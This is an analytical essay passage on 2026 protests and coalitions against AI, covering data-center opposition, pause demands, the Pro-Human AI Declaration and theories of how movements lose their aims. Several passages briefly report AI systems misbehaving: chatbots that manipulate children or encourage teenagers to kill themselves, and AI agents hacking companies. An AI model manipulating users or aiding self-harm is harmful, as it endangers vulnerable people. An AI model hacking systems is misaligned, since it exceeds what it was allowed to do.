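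Humans First may also have done little to mobilize these people. In Kenilworth, residents had been fighting the data center at council meetings before they joined the national event. One of them, Renee Spaziani, decided to help organize the protest after seeing a Facebook advertisement, though there is no record that Humans First paid for it. She learned about Kremer's part in January 6 from a journalist on the day of the protest. Some progressives had written to her beforehand, worried about the group's politics. The protesters who spoke to Transformer included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties, and most knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

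Opponents of data centers, like opponents of gas terminals and toxic waste, needed somebody to connect separate local groups. Humans First gave them a shared protest date and national press coverage, much less than the training and advice Lois Gibbs's clearinghouse provided. Kremer's group planned to start training organizers more deliberately after the protests.

### Water in July, extinction elsewhere

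The website for the July protests listed secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise as the dangers of data centers. Residents of Howell Township had made nearly the same complaints. In the announcement, Kremer also objected to "the dangerous AI systems being built within them."

Kremer also thinks people alive today will face no bigger fight than this one, because AI "could wipe us off the face of the planet," according to The New Republic. But she told the Washington Examiner that she joined out of concern about chatbots that manipulate children or help people harm themselves. Before the rebranding, Spitfire News reports, she led a group to the office of Florida's House speaker to demand a vote on a bill requiring a parent's permission for children to use companion chatbots.

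A preview copy of Humans First's campaign page, *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked*, lists existential risk last among seven dangers from AI, after surveillance, jobs, children, values, the economy and national security. This order would suit an audience that worries more about everyday harms. The page also connects AI's dangers to local data centers by saying that companies are training these systems in buildings their communities never agreed to host. This is an example of frame bridging, which means linking separate grievances in one message. The link won't hold for every town, because many data centers mainly run finished models.

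Humans First made its main proposal on advanced AI in May, before it turned to data centers. More than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them (Axios). The signers also included Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a longstanding advocate of AI regulation, according to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*. The demand is serious, but like the safety condition in Sanders's bill, it covers only deployment and would not pause frontier development.

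Humans First asks for less on data centers than many of the people who marched under its name. On its campaign page, the group opposes a national moratorium and defends each community's right to demand transparency and a fair deal. A company could satisfy that position and still build a data center if it offered the town generous terms. But the crowd in Kenilworth wanted to stop data center development altogether.

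Even sympathetic journalists confuse the two campaigns. The New Republic described the May letter as a plea to slow data center construction, but the passage the magazine quoted is about vetting AI models.

### The bus tour and the AI companies' offices

In August, Humans First announced a national bus tour called the "Data Center Revolt." Its main argument, according to Parks (2026) in *Tea Party founder launches nationwide 'Data Center Revolt'*, is that residents are subsidizing wealthy corporations without having a say. The bus covered more than 8,000 miles in five weeks and made over 35 stops, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *قواعد ترامب تصطدم بعمالقة التقنية وتناهض «الذكاء الفائق»* (2026). It finished in the San Francisco area with visits to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

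Humans First made different demands from pause activists, who protest at some of the same sites. It wanted firmer rules on both AI development and data center construction, and its 13-point charter focuses on citizens' rights, local control over where facilities go, and a ban on using them for unconstitutional surveillance. Kylie Jane Kremer, a senior adviser to the group, said it was not against AI and wanted the communities that host data centers to benefit from them. None of the demands in Al Bayan's article would stop a company from building superintelligence, although the headline describes Trump's base as opposing it.

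These visits were the closest the campaign came to involving data center opponents in action on advanced AI. Al Bayan gives no crowd sizes and doesn't say whether anyone from the July protests took part. Other activists organized the "Freeze AI Now" walkout two weeks later. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, AI researchers and community members protested at its headquarters (Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). Nobody seems to have tracked whether people from the July protests joined either event. Humans First may not be able to find out, because it reached many of the July protesters only through local groups.

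### Conservatives and the White House

Data centers are a much easier subject than extinction for recruiting on the right. In a Heatmap survey cited by Media Matters, 63% of Trump's 2024 voters said they would oppose a data center near their home, compared with 78% of Kamala Harris's voters. A far smaller share of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction in the October ABC News poll. Kremer could therefore start from a view that most of her audience already held.

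She could not win the president's support. Axios reported in May that even the officials who favored testing new models thought the letter went too far in demanding government approval of them. By August, people close to the administration were telling Axios that nobody in Humans First had any influence in the White House. They had an obvious reason to belittle the group, but there is little evidence that they were wrong. In September, when the heads of the AI companies were calling for a slowdown, Trump wanted to speed up, according to CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon*.

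Kremer and Barron avoid blaming Trump personally. They say technology billionaires have bought influence around him and that he will eventually listen to his base. This lets a Trump voter oppose his policy without feeling disloyal. It also makes campaigning against him awkward for the group if he never changes his mind.

Other conservatives attacked Humans First even after it became openly conservative, and the change may have made the attacks worse, according to Transformer. Some free-market Republicans dislike Kremer's populism as much as her views on AI. Nathan Leamer, who works for a group allied with the industry's largest political fund, compared her to a French general who led the storming of the Bastille.

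Other safety advocates are trying to reach Republicans without a mass movement. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million campaign for Republican lawmakers who support AI safeguards, beginning with Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds (Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*). That money can reward politicians for voting for a safety bill even if their constituents are indifferent to it. Humans First can instead offer politicians the support of voters with strong feelings, though mostly about a data center in their town.

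## Joint marches and a shared declaration

Humans First put extinction near the bottom of its list when it campaigned against data centers. By contrast, groups that exist to demand a pause can march alone with that precise demand or march with people who have other complaints about AI. In 2026 they tried both in San Francisco and London, and PauseAI also signed a declaration with unions, parents' groups and Christian organizations.

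### A narrow demand in San Francisco

Stop the AI Race marched without a large coalition on March 21. Its head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, told Understanding AI that he mainly wanted to reach Anthropic employees who had joined believing the company "would scale responsibly." This helps explain why the demand was conditional, since an employee who shares the protesters' fears can support a pause that binds every competitor without asking Anthropic to pause alone.

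About 200 people came, compared with around 25 at earlier AI safety protests in the United States. Most of those the reporter interviewed worried chiefly about AI taking over the world and killing people, but several speakers talked about chatbots that had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves. Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley, had come straight from his son's sixth birthday party and teared up as he wondered whether the boy would survive. The protest still demanded a pause, though the speeches covered a broader range of concerns.

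The group rallied again on September 17 outside Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. A local television report, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026), described people gathering to express "their disapproval of artificial intelligence." Even when organizers choose a precise demand, journalists may describe the protest in more general terms.

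### Two demands on one march in London

On February 28, three weeks before the San Francisco protest, PauseAI marched past technology companies' offices in London with a new British group called Pull the Plug. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Pull the Plug's founders were Frieda Lurken, who helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor.

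The two groups advertised the march with different demands. On its sign-up page, *PauseAI x Pull the Plug*, PauseAI UK called on the head of every AI company to support a pause in principle. Every other company would have to pause at the same time, and independent auditors would check that companies and countries honored a treaty. On its own page, *March Against The Machines*, Pull the Plug asked the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. That page did not mention a pause.

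A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts and then make recommendations. The demand for an assembly is compatible with the demand for a pause, since an assembly could recommend one. It could also recommend faster development, because Pull the Plug's proposal only covers who decides.

PauseAI's press release (2026) presented the whole march as a demand for company leaders to back a pause. At least one participant from outside the safety movement, a volunteer for the climate group Extinction Rebellion, remembered it that way too. "We were asking for a pause," she wrote in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026). But she also described the mood as "a collective intake of breath," which suggests she meant something looser than an audited treaty.

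She estimated the crowd in the thousands, which is far too high. Transformer put it at 300 at its peak, PauseAI at more than 300, and Pull the Plug at 500 over the whole day, including an indoor discussion afterwards.

Many of these people had probably never followed the debate about AI safety. The protesters Transformer asked hadn't been following that week's widely reported dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but they often brought up data centers and water. Global Action Plan supported the march and was also coordinating demonstrations against data centers across Britain that weekend. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were copying artists' work, and one had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything."

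### Hazelden's complaint and the replies

Phil Hazelden, a programmer, had never been to a protest before the one he describes in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (Hazelden, 2026). He expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it, but is otherwise optimistic about AI. He called most of the speeches "frankly dumb." One speaker attacked monopolies and companies' duties to shareholders, which he thought irrelevant to OpenAI and Anthropic. Another objected to nuclear power for data centers. Hazelden also disliked a chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement, and felt he had lent his presence to a "generic lefty anti-big-tech thing."

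Hazelden guessed that about half the placards were PauseAI's and a third were Pull the Plug's. But he thought Pull the Plug and the other organizers had picked most of the speakers, and that speakers set the tone more than the crowd did. If he is right, a pause group can supply half the marchers at a protest without controlling its message.

Hazelden's account of the discussion afterwards shows how a demand can weaken without anyone opposing it. People discussed their concerns at about a dozen tables. At his table, three people worried mainly about extinction and three about other things, but their summary put extinction first on a long list. Members of another table reported that they all agreed people should be able to hide the AI button in apps such as WhatsApp. A group that looks for something everyone can accept will often end up with a small request like this.

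Others on PauseAI's side were happier with the joint march. A full-time volunteer replied to Hazelden that it had brought more people without weakening the message much, and that fear of losing power to machines can lead people to fear extinction. Another marcher had tried to start a chant about everyone dying, which caught on a little, but Hazelden did not hear it. PauseAI's British members then argued at length over whether "techbro" was a useful word, and those who opposed the word seem to have won.

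Lurken, from Pull the Plug, told Transformer that both sides had good points and that campaigners could discuss present harms and "less likely but very serious scenarios" together. The comment is friendly to PauseAI, but it treats the outcome PauseAI considers most urgent as unlikely.

Hazelden said he might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held jointly with a group he dislikes. He is only one person, and the march clearly brought in more people than it put off. But a small organization can't easily spare volunteers who care about its central demand.

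### Whose supporters came?

The march was at least four times as large as PauseAI's protest in London the previous June, which drew between a few dozen and about 75 people. It is harder to tell how much of that growth came from PauseAI itself.

The director of PauseAI UK, Joseph Miller, says the two groups turned out in equal numbers (Miller 2026, *One year of PauseAI UK*). One marcher who replied to Hazelden guessed that Pull the Plug supporters outnumbered PauseAI supporters three to one. If 300 people marched, PauseAI brought 150 by Miller's account and 75 by the marcher's. The lower figure would mean that PauseAI's turnout had grown little or not at all since June.

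Miller's account is more plausible. A commenter on his post recalled that more than 100 people had signed up for the June protest and about 75 had come. For February, 227 signed up on PauseAI's page, so a similar turnout rate would have brought up to 170 people. Some Pull the Plug supporters may also have signed up there, because the page named both groups.

The same commenter objected to Miller's claim that attendance at PauseAI's protests was doubling roughly every seven months. That trend includes all 300 marchers, though about half had come through a group that was not asking for a pause. Counting everyone at a joint march can therefore overstate how fast support for a pause is growing.

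### The same route, two weeks apart

In September, PauseAI began to attract far more people on its own. According to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), tens of thousands signed up within days after reports of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Miller told the newspaper that only he and one other campaigner had attended the group's first British protest, in 2023.

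PauseAI held its largest rally on November 21, marching from the BBC's headquarters in central London to the prime minister's office in Downing Street. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Jordan Mills, 2026) reports around 1,000 protesters, apparently PauseAI's own figure. They demanded a moratorium on advanced AI until there were verifiable safety measures and democratic controls. A report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026), puts the crowd in the hundreds and describes speakers calling for stricter regulation, but does not mention the moratorium.

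The September surge in sign-ups led to rather few marchers. "Tens of thousands" reasonably means at least 20,000 people, so 1,000 marchers would equal at most 5% of those who signed up. Many of those people presumably lived far from London.

On December 5, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion also marched from the BBC to Downing Street. Jordan Mills reports that hundreds of demonstrators walked behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Protesters complained about lost jobs and growing inequality, according to the Telugu-language news site Gulte, and called for controls on data center growth.

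The official demands no longer included a pause. In *Let People Control AI*, its call for the march, Pull The Plug asked for regulation and for citizens' assemblies whose decisions would bind the government, and said it was not "anti-AI." Its list of harms covered misinformation, surveillance, copyright, public services and the environment, but not extinction. People could join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student section of the march through the group's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*. A few marchers still carried the older message, including one whose placard read "Stop AI before it stops us."

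It is unclear whether the two groups chose to part. There is no firm evidence of a quarrel, though two marches on the same route within a fortnight look like a split. Pull the Plug invited "any and all organisations" to join it in December. Miller had called the February march a great success in building a coalition and planned a much larger protest to follow. Lurken's background also makes Extinction Rebellion an obvious partner, whatever she thought of PauseAI.

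The groups had reasons to hold separate events. Miller wrote that PauseAI UK focuses on human-level and superhuman AI instead of current harms. He saw short-term incentives to weaken its demand for a pause, and was glad that the name PauseAI made this harder. Pull the Plug has not committed to a pause, so it gave up nothing when it left the pause out in December.

### Wider coalitions in San Francisco

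Coalitions in San Francisco also broadened their demands that autumn. Stop the AI Race was one of 18 partners in the "Freeze AI Now" walkout on October 20. Another was Humans in Control, a grassroots group founded by Vael Gates. Gates (2026), *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, says there may be little time left to slow AI down. Most of the other partners were progressive, climate, youth or women's organizations.

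The extinction argument was still prominent in the walkout's publicity. On its campaign page, the organizer, Irreplaceable, quoted someone who put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. But it is hard to tell what the partners meant by a freeze. A nurse could want a freeze on AI in hospitals, and Food & Water Watch had already spent months campaigning for one on data center construction.

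At a march in the city on November 14, halting AI progress was one of several reported demands, alongside others about data centers, jobs, schools and weapons. Weapons may be the most promising other issue for pause activists. Transformer saw research from Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, suggesting that autonomous weapons are the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. PauseAI's organizing director had spoken about them at the February march in London.

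| Protest in 2026 | Organizers | Turnout | What happened to the pause demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, February 28 | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others | About 300 marching | Stayed in PauseAI's materials, absent from Pull the Plug's |
| San Francisco, March 21 | Stop the AI Race | About 200 | Stayed |
| San Francisco, October 20 | Irreplaceable and partners | About two dozen | Weakened to an unspecific "freeze" |
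| London, November 21 | PauseAI | Hundreds, or around 1,000 | Stayed |
| London, December 5 | Pull the Plug, Extinction Rebellion | Hundreds | Vanished from the official demands |

Allies seem to have helped PauseAI in February, when it was still very small, but a longer list of grievances did not reliably bring a larger crowd. The two later London marches are the fairest comparison because they took place within two weeks of each other, and there is no sign that the broader one was bigger. The San Francisco walkout is a weaker test because it was on a Tuesday and people could attend events elsewhere.

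September's news probably raised PauseAI's turnout more than any ally had. It made extinction seem urgent to people who had no data center nearby and had not lost a job. Even so, 1,000 people is a small crowd for London, given that a single data center proposal drew hundreds in Howell Township.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Organizations can also cooperate without appearing together in public. In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute, which has long warned about extreme risks from AI, gathered a coalition in New Orleans to approve a set of principles. The institute published them on March 4 as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

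*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has brought together a more varied group than any march against AI. Its website displays the logos of more than 40 supporting organizations, including SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, the parents' group Parents RISE!, the Congress of Christian Leaders and PauseAI. Steve Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader also supported it.

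One of the 33 principles is that work on superintelligence "should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus" that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is strong public support. This prohibition would not pause the development of other frontier AI.

Two other principles could restrict companies sooner. One opposes AI systems designed to improve themselves autonomously, and the other calls for independent review of some highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them. Here the declaration goes further than both the safety condition in Sanders's data center bill and the Humans First letter to Trump, which concern the release of finished models.

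The supporters committed to fairly little, however. They agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a teachers' union could sign because of the sections on children and work without having a firm position on superintelligence. Even the institute's launch announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), left out the superintelligence clause and instead highlighted labels for AI-generated content, criminal liability for executives and a ban on legal personhood for AI. The demand for a pause survived in a different form, but a reader of the announcement could miss it.

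Public opinion does not seem to explain this reticence. In the organizers' own poll, 69% agreed with the superintelligence clause and 9% disagreed, according to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. As with other polls on AI, agreement with a statement is weak evidence of how much people care about the issue.

The declaration also omits data centers, which had produced the largest local protests against AI. Its principles cover children, families, work, privacy, monopolies and corporate liability, but not electricity, water or land. The omission may have made it easier to include construction unions' allies and conservatives who favor development, though the institute gives no reason for it.

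Some supporters later had a chance to campaign on frontier AI, when Congress considered the June draft that would have limited state laws on AI development. Public Citizen and the Tech Oversight Project both opposed it, but they emphasized children rather than superintelligence.

Public Citizen and the women's group UltraViolet went further in October by joining Irreplaceable's walkout. This is the clearest case of signers from outside the safety movement backing a demand that resembles the clause, though they may have had other kinds of freeze in mind.

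It is less clear whether the unions promoted the clause. Some weeks after the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute signed the declaration, Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that labor's challenge was to turn its concerns into a movement with "clearly defined goals and win conditions," which the declaration's 33 principles do not provide.

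## Would a broad coalition help or displace the demand for a pause?

A teachers' union and PauseAI could both support the Pro-Human AI Declaration because it committed them to very little. Members of a working alliance have to share money and speakers and decide which demand comes first. Anton Leicht expects the demand for a pause to lose out in those decisions. Sociologists have studied this kind of displacement for more than a century, and they disagree about how common it is.

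### How organizations lose their aims

The sociologist Robert Michels gave the classic account of how an organization's survival can displace its original aim in *Political Parties* (1911), which drew mostly on Germany's Social Democrats. The party needed a large organization to replace capitalism, and a large organization needs full-time officials. These officials run the newspapers, control the money and know the procedures better than ordinary members do. They also depend on the party for their living, so they avoid anything that might provoke the government into suppressing it. Eventually they care more about keeping the party going than about replacing capitalism.

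In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton described a less selfish version, which he called the displacement of goals. An office adopts a rule because following it usually serves some purpose. Staff who earn praise and promotion by following the rule then keep following it when it no longer helps. Similarly, a campaign group that judges its organizers by turnout could choose whichever slogan draws the biggest crowd.

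Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in a 1966 article, *Social Movement Organizations*, that Michels had described only one possible outcome. Movements can also become more radical, split or disband, depending on their circumstances. Zald and Ash thought groups with strict entry requirements were better protected from pressure to change their goals than groups anyone could join, but more likely to split. They distinguished coalitions, in which groups pool resources but keep separate identities, from mergers.

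Two American movements of the 1890s relied on allies, with opposite results. The People's Party, or Populists, grew out of farmers' organizations in the South and West. Its 1892 platform demanded public ownership of the railroads, government loans against stored crops, an income tax, and unlimited coinage of silver, which farmers expected to raise crop prices. Silver was the demand that most easily won support outside the movement, and mine owners helped pay to promote it. When the Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan on a silver platform in 1896, the Populists nominated him too. Silver dominated the campaign, Bryan lost, and the party soon collapsed. The historian Lawrence Goodwyn called the silver campaign a "shadow movement" that had replaced the farmers' real program. Other historians judge it less harshly. The country did later adopt an income tax, but by then no sizable Populist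 party was left to press for the other demands.

The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893, worked with almost anyone without giving up its aim. It supported Republicans and Democrats, including politicians who drank, as long as they voted against the liquor trade. It campaigned for local bans, then state bans, and from 1913 for a constitutional amendment, which the states ratified in 1919. Its money came largely from Protestant churches, and a small group of salaried officials set its policy. Michels would have expected such officials to grow cautious, but they held to one demand for a quarter of a century. The League kept its aim but was wrong about Prohibition, which the country repealed in 1933.

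The Populists had many demands and let a much larger party choose which one to campaign on. The League had only one demand, had its own income, and didn't need to stay loyal to any ally. A movement also seems more likely to drift from its goal when supporters can't tell whether they are getting closer to it. Like the League, PauseAI has a single demand, but its finances are less secure. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, and in mid-2026 it had enough money to last only until October.

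### The case for allies

Alex McCoy told Transformer that AI safety advocates will never overcome the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, so they need allies who already have power. He would put the people AI harms most at the center of the movement because they will fight hardest.

John Sherman, who worries mainly about extinction, says campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination." His example is an imagined Ohio family. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data center is going up behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager is doing on ChatGPT. Sherman wants ordinary people to spread the warning in their own communities, and customers, workers and voters to make unsafe AI bad for business.

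PauseAI agrees that politicians need a constituency, but it wants one that cares specifically about catastrophic risk. Maxime Fournes, who runs the group and used to work in finance, compares politicians to fund managers. A manager who loses money when everyone else does will keep most clients, while one who loses money alone goes out of business. A politician who is alone in warning about extinction takes the same risk, and a visible movement reduces it.

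In their strategy post, da Rui and Fournes list drift and capture among the ways PauseAI could fail, and they want to keep the group separate from general anti-AI feeling. National chapters may add to its founding documents but not contradict them, and the central organization can withdraw a chapter's right to use the name. This central control resembles the Anti-Saloon League's. Yet PauseAI also uses other concerns about AI to introduce its own, as in its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job", which starts with fear of unemployment and moves on to extinction. In France, the campaign attracted six partner organizations and held demonstrations in three cities at once.

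These rules can control what a chapter publishes, but not why people join. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the post, estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. He says the group still steers its conversations with politicians back to extinction. If his estimate is right, many members already join PauseAI because of other grievances, and many of them might be content with something less than a pause.

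Accounts also differ on whether people who join over current harms come to support a pause. Da Rui and Fournes say that in the discussion after the February march in London, people who had come over current harms began to support a pause on their own. A participant replied that nobody at the event seemed to change their mind, and complained that PauseAI's own speaker had not mentioned extinction during the march.

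Politicians sometimes act without public pressure. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models, Fable and Mythos, because of their hacking abilities, and no visible public campaign had asked for this. Fournes conceded that politicians can act this way, but he argued that when one official makes a policy overnight, another can undo it just as fast, and that only organized public support makes a policy last. His argument is reasonable for a treaty, which would have to survive several changes of government.

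The evidence is less favorable to the idea that anger about jobs will lead people to act politically. In experiments in several countries, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* found that political messages about AI's economic effects changed people's policy views but made them less likely to take political action. This result may not apply to a union or a town meeting, where people have an employer or local official to pressure, unlike people reading a message in an experiment.

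### The case against

Leicht's main argument, made in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), is that a popular movement needs a demand that stays the same for years, whereas good safety policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, for instance, would now be demanding something obsolete. Progress is also invisible, because nobody can measure a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners could count road deaths, which let them move from seat belts to car design to speed limits. Leicht expects members to turn to related causes that are easier to understand and more popular, such as opposition to big technology companies.

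Fournes's partial answer is that the movement can keep a simple slogan while policy organizations work out the details. Leicht objects that a useless law can easily satisfy a vague slogan. He prefers separate groups that each speak for a narrow constituency. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on legislation against sexual images of children. So he accepts that everyday grievances can move legislators, but he doesn't want the safety movement to use those grievances to recruit.

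Masley asks readers to imagine two candidates, one who wants to regulate the AI industry heavily to prevent catastrophes and one who wants to ban data centers. He suspects voters would see the second as tougher on AI. A politician who passed a data center moratorium would then get the credit, and anyone who later proposed rules for frontier models would seem to be asking for an unnecessary second AI bill.

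Masley also worries about honesty. Safety advocates already ask the public to believe something startling, so they need to be right about simple facts such as how much water a data center uses. Exaggerated environmental claims also tend to go with the belief that AI is useless, and people who believe that have little reason to fear that it will take over. He objects to recruiting people with false claims, but says he still wants safety advocates to build relationships with opponents of data centers.

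In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) support residents' right to object but think the companies may be happy to have the argument over data centers. A company can lose many local fights and still get most of what it wants, which is to capture the value of whole industries, from legal services to medicine. They would tax AI computing, limit corporate money in politics and build AI under public control. They also describe most of the current political debate about safety as marketing, and they don't want campaigns to turn into arguments about superintelligence.

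Other critics of the industry distrust the safety movement for similar reasons. Chen's *The Siren Song of AI Safety* urges people who care about present harms to resist the "AI safety" banner, because it could produce a technical bureaucracy that leaves companies' demand for data unchallenged. Pause groups fear that their allies will displace them, and some of those allies fear the reverse. Both fears have some basis, since unions and environmental groups have far more members, while safety groups have wealthy donors and well-known experts.

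### Four ways to lose the demand

The demand for a pause could drop out of a coalition's program in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence. Critics often speak of this displacement as a single danger.

| Mechanism | How it would work | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out of attention | Campaigners and legislators spend their limited time on easier issues | The same people do less about frontier AI after they take up data centers, jobs or child safety |
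| Bargaining away | Negotiators give up the pause to get what larger partners want | Successive drafts of a bill lose their limits on AI development, and the partners still support it |
| Loss of credibility | Officials discount safety experts because of the company they keep | Offices that used to consult the experts stop, and cite their allies as the reason |
| Partisan sorting | One party adopts the cause and the other rejects it | Party differences over limits on frontier AI widen, and only one party sponsors bills |

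The survey experiments described earlier found little crowding out in people's opinions, but legislators have limited time, so work on data centers could still displace work on a pause. Senator Sanders is the best case to check because he took up data centers early, and he still went on to demand a pause. In August 2026, about eight months after he first called for a moratorium on data centers, he wrote to Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg asking them to "Pause AI development," according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). His bill to pause advanced AI followed in September.

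Sanders may be unusual, though. He had met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known advocates of stopping AI, in February. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that when Ocasio-Cortez announced the data center bill with him, she used "existential" to describe problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. It calls safety a "very junior partner" in the coalition. Masley says he is unsure whether politicians will treat a moratorium as a substitute for rules on models. New York has both, which counts against that possibility.

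A more serious danger is that the coalition would bargain away the details that matter for safety. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that these will be the first to go, because labor and environmental groups have bigger lobbies than safety advocates. He also expects politicians to want a victory before the next presidential primaries, and a treaty takes much longer to negotiate than a domestic ban. He predicts that the United States will pause and leave the hard international part for later. Companies would then regroup in other countries, which he considers worse for safety than no pause.

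Leicht suggested that the coalition might drop, for example, a ban on chip exports and limits on AI that companies use internally. A reader commenting on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to his essay, pointed out that the Sanders bill already contained an export ban. The bill has no limits on internal use, so its text matches only one of his two examples. But it hasn't gone through any real negotiation yet, and Congress could still remove the export ban.

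The negotiations over preemption are closer to a real test, but a mixed one, because the FRONTIER Act offers federal rules in exchange for overriding state laws on frontier AI. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that the earlier coalition against preemption succeeded because its members only had to agree on what they opposed. To win a pause, the allies would also have to agree on which systems it covered and how to enforce it, because Congress would have to define both in law.

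Leicht predicted in 2025 that if safety funders set up a movement, opponents would use this to dismiss genuine public concern as astroturf. Critics made that accusation against Humans First the following year. Safety advocates don't seem to have lost their influence in Congress as a result, where members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act days after the group's July protests.

Some of the worst publicity came from people whose main concern was extinction. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want AI shut down. In April 2026 police arrested a man for throwing a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He had reportedly written about extinction risk and posted 34 messages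 on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack. A movement that avoided data center campaigns and alliances with unions would still risk this kind of publicity. Transformer suggests that political organizing gives angry people a better outlet than violence.

Opinion on AI had barely split by party in 2025, when 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about it, according to Transformer. The October 2026 ABC News poll found a wide party gap on extinction, but it asked a different question, so it doesn't prove that opinion has divided since. Repeating the Pew question and comparing the parties' answers would be a better check.

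The clearest division over the data center bill so far is between each party's populists and its moderates. The Republican Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with its aims, while moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner rejected it. Leicht reports that moderates called it "idiocy" and "China First" within hours. He expects other moderates to use attacks on the moratorium as an easy way to show that they aren't against technology.

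An alliance of populists has its own tensions. McCoy spoke of making "weird bedfellows" in the fight against AI companies. Spitfire News questioned whether progressives should want some of these allies, because Senator Blackburn had implied that her online safety bill would limit what children could read about LGBTQ people.

### Rival candidates in the 2026 primaries

Democratic primaries tested whether safety donors and the Sanders camp could work together. In North Carolina's fourth district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee. A super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Foushee, who narrowly won in March, according to Understanding AI. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote the safety bill SB 1047, ran against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff.

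Much of the quarrel was about money. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light regulation, had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races by June. Safety donors responded with their own super PACs, and Anthropic helped pay for Carson's network. But Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders wants Democrats to refuse super PAC money, especially from groups linked to AI. His adviser Faiz Shakir accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development."

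Both camps backed Alex Bores, a candidate in Manhattan and the state legislator behind New York's RAISE Act. Sanders's outside group endorsed him, according to The New York Sun's *Bernie Sanders’s Outside Group Endorses Pro-AI Safety Candidate*. The journalist Wimbish reported that progressive organizations also funded a new super PAC, which spent $250,000 on videos attacking the AI billionaires who opposed him. But one progressive commenting on Transformer's article said that many of his acquaintances had liked Bores when OpenAI was spending against him, then liked him less once Anthropic began funding him.

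Three races are too few to establish a pattern, and the candidates differed on much besides AI. But distrust of donors explains the rivalry better than any of the four mechanisms in the table. Unlike the Anti-Saloon League, which didn't take its money from brewers, part of the safety movement takes money from a company that builds frontier AI. Activists who protest outside Anthropic's office will probably find it easier than Carson to win the left's trust.

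However, they have less to offer a candidate. In August, Axios reported in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) that none of the likely Democratic presidential contenders it asked about Sanders' proposed pause answered directly. McCoy and PauseAI would expect this from politicians who don't yet see many votes in a pause.
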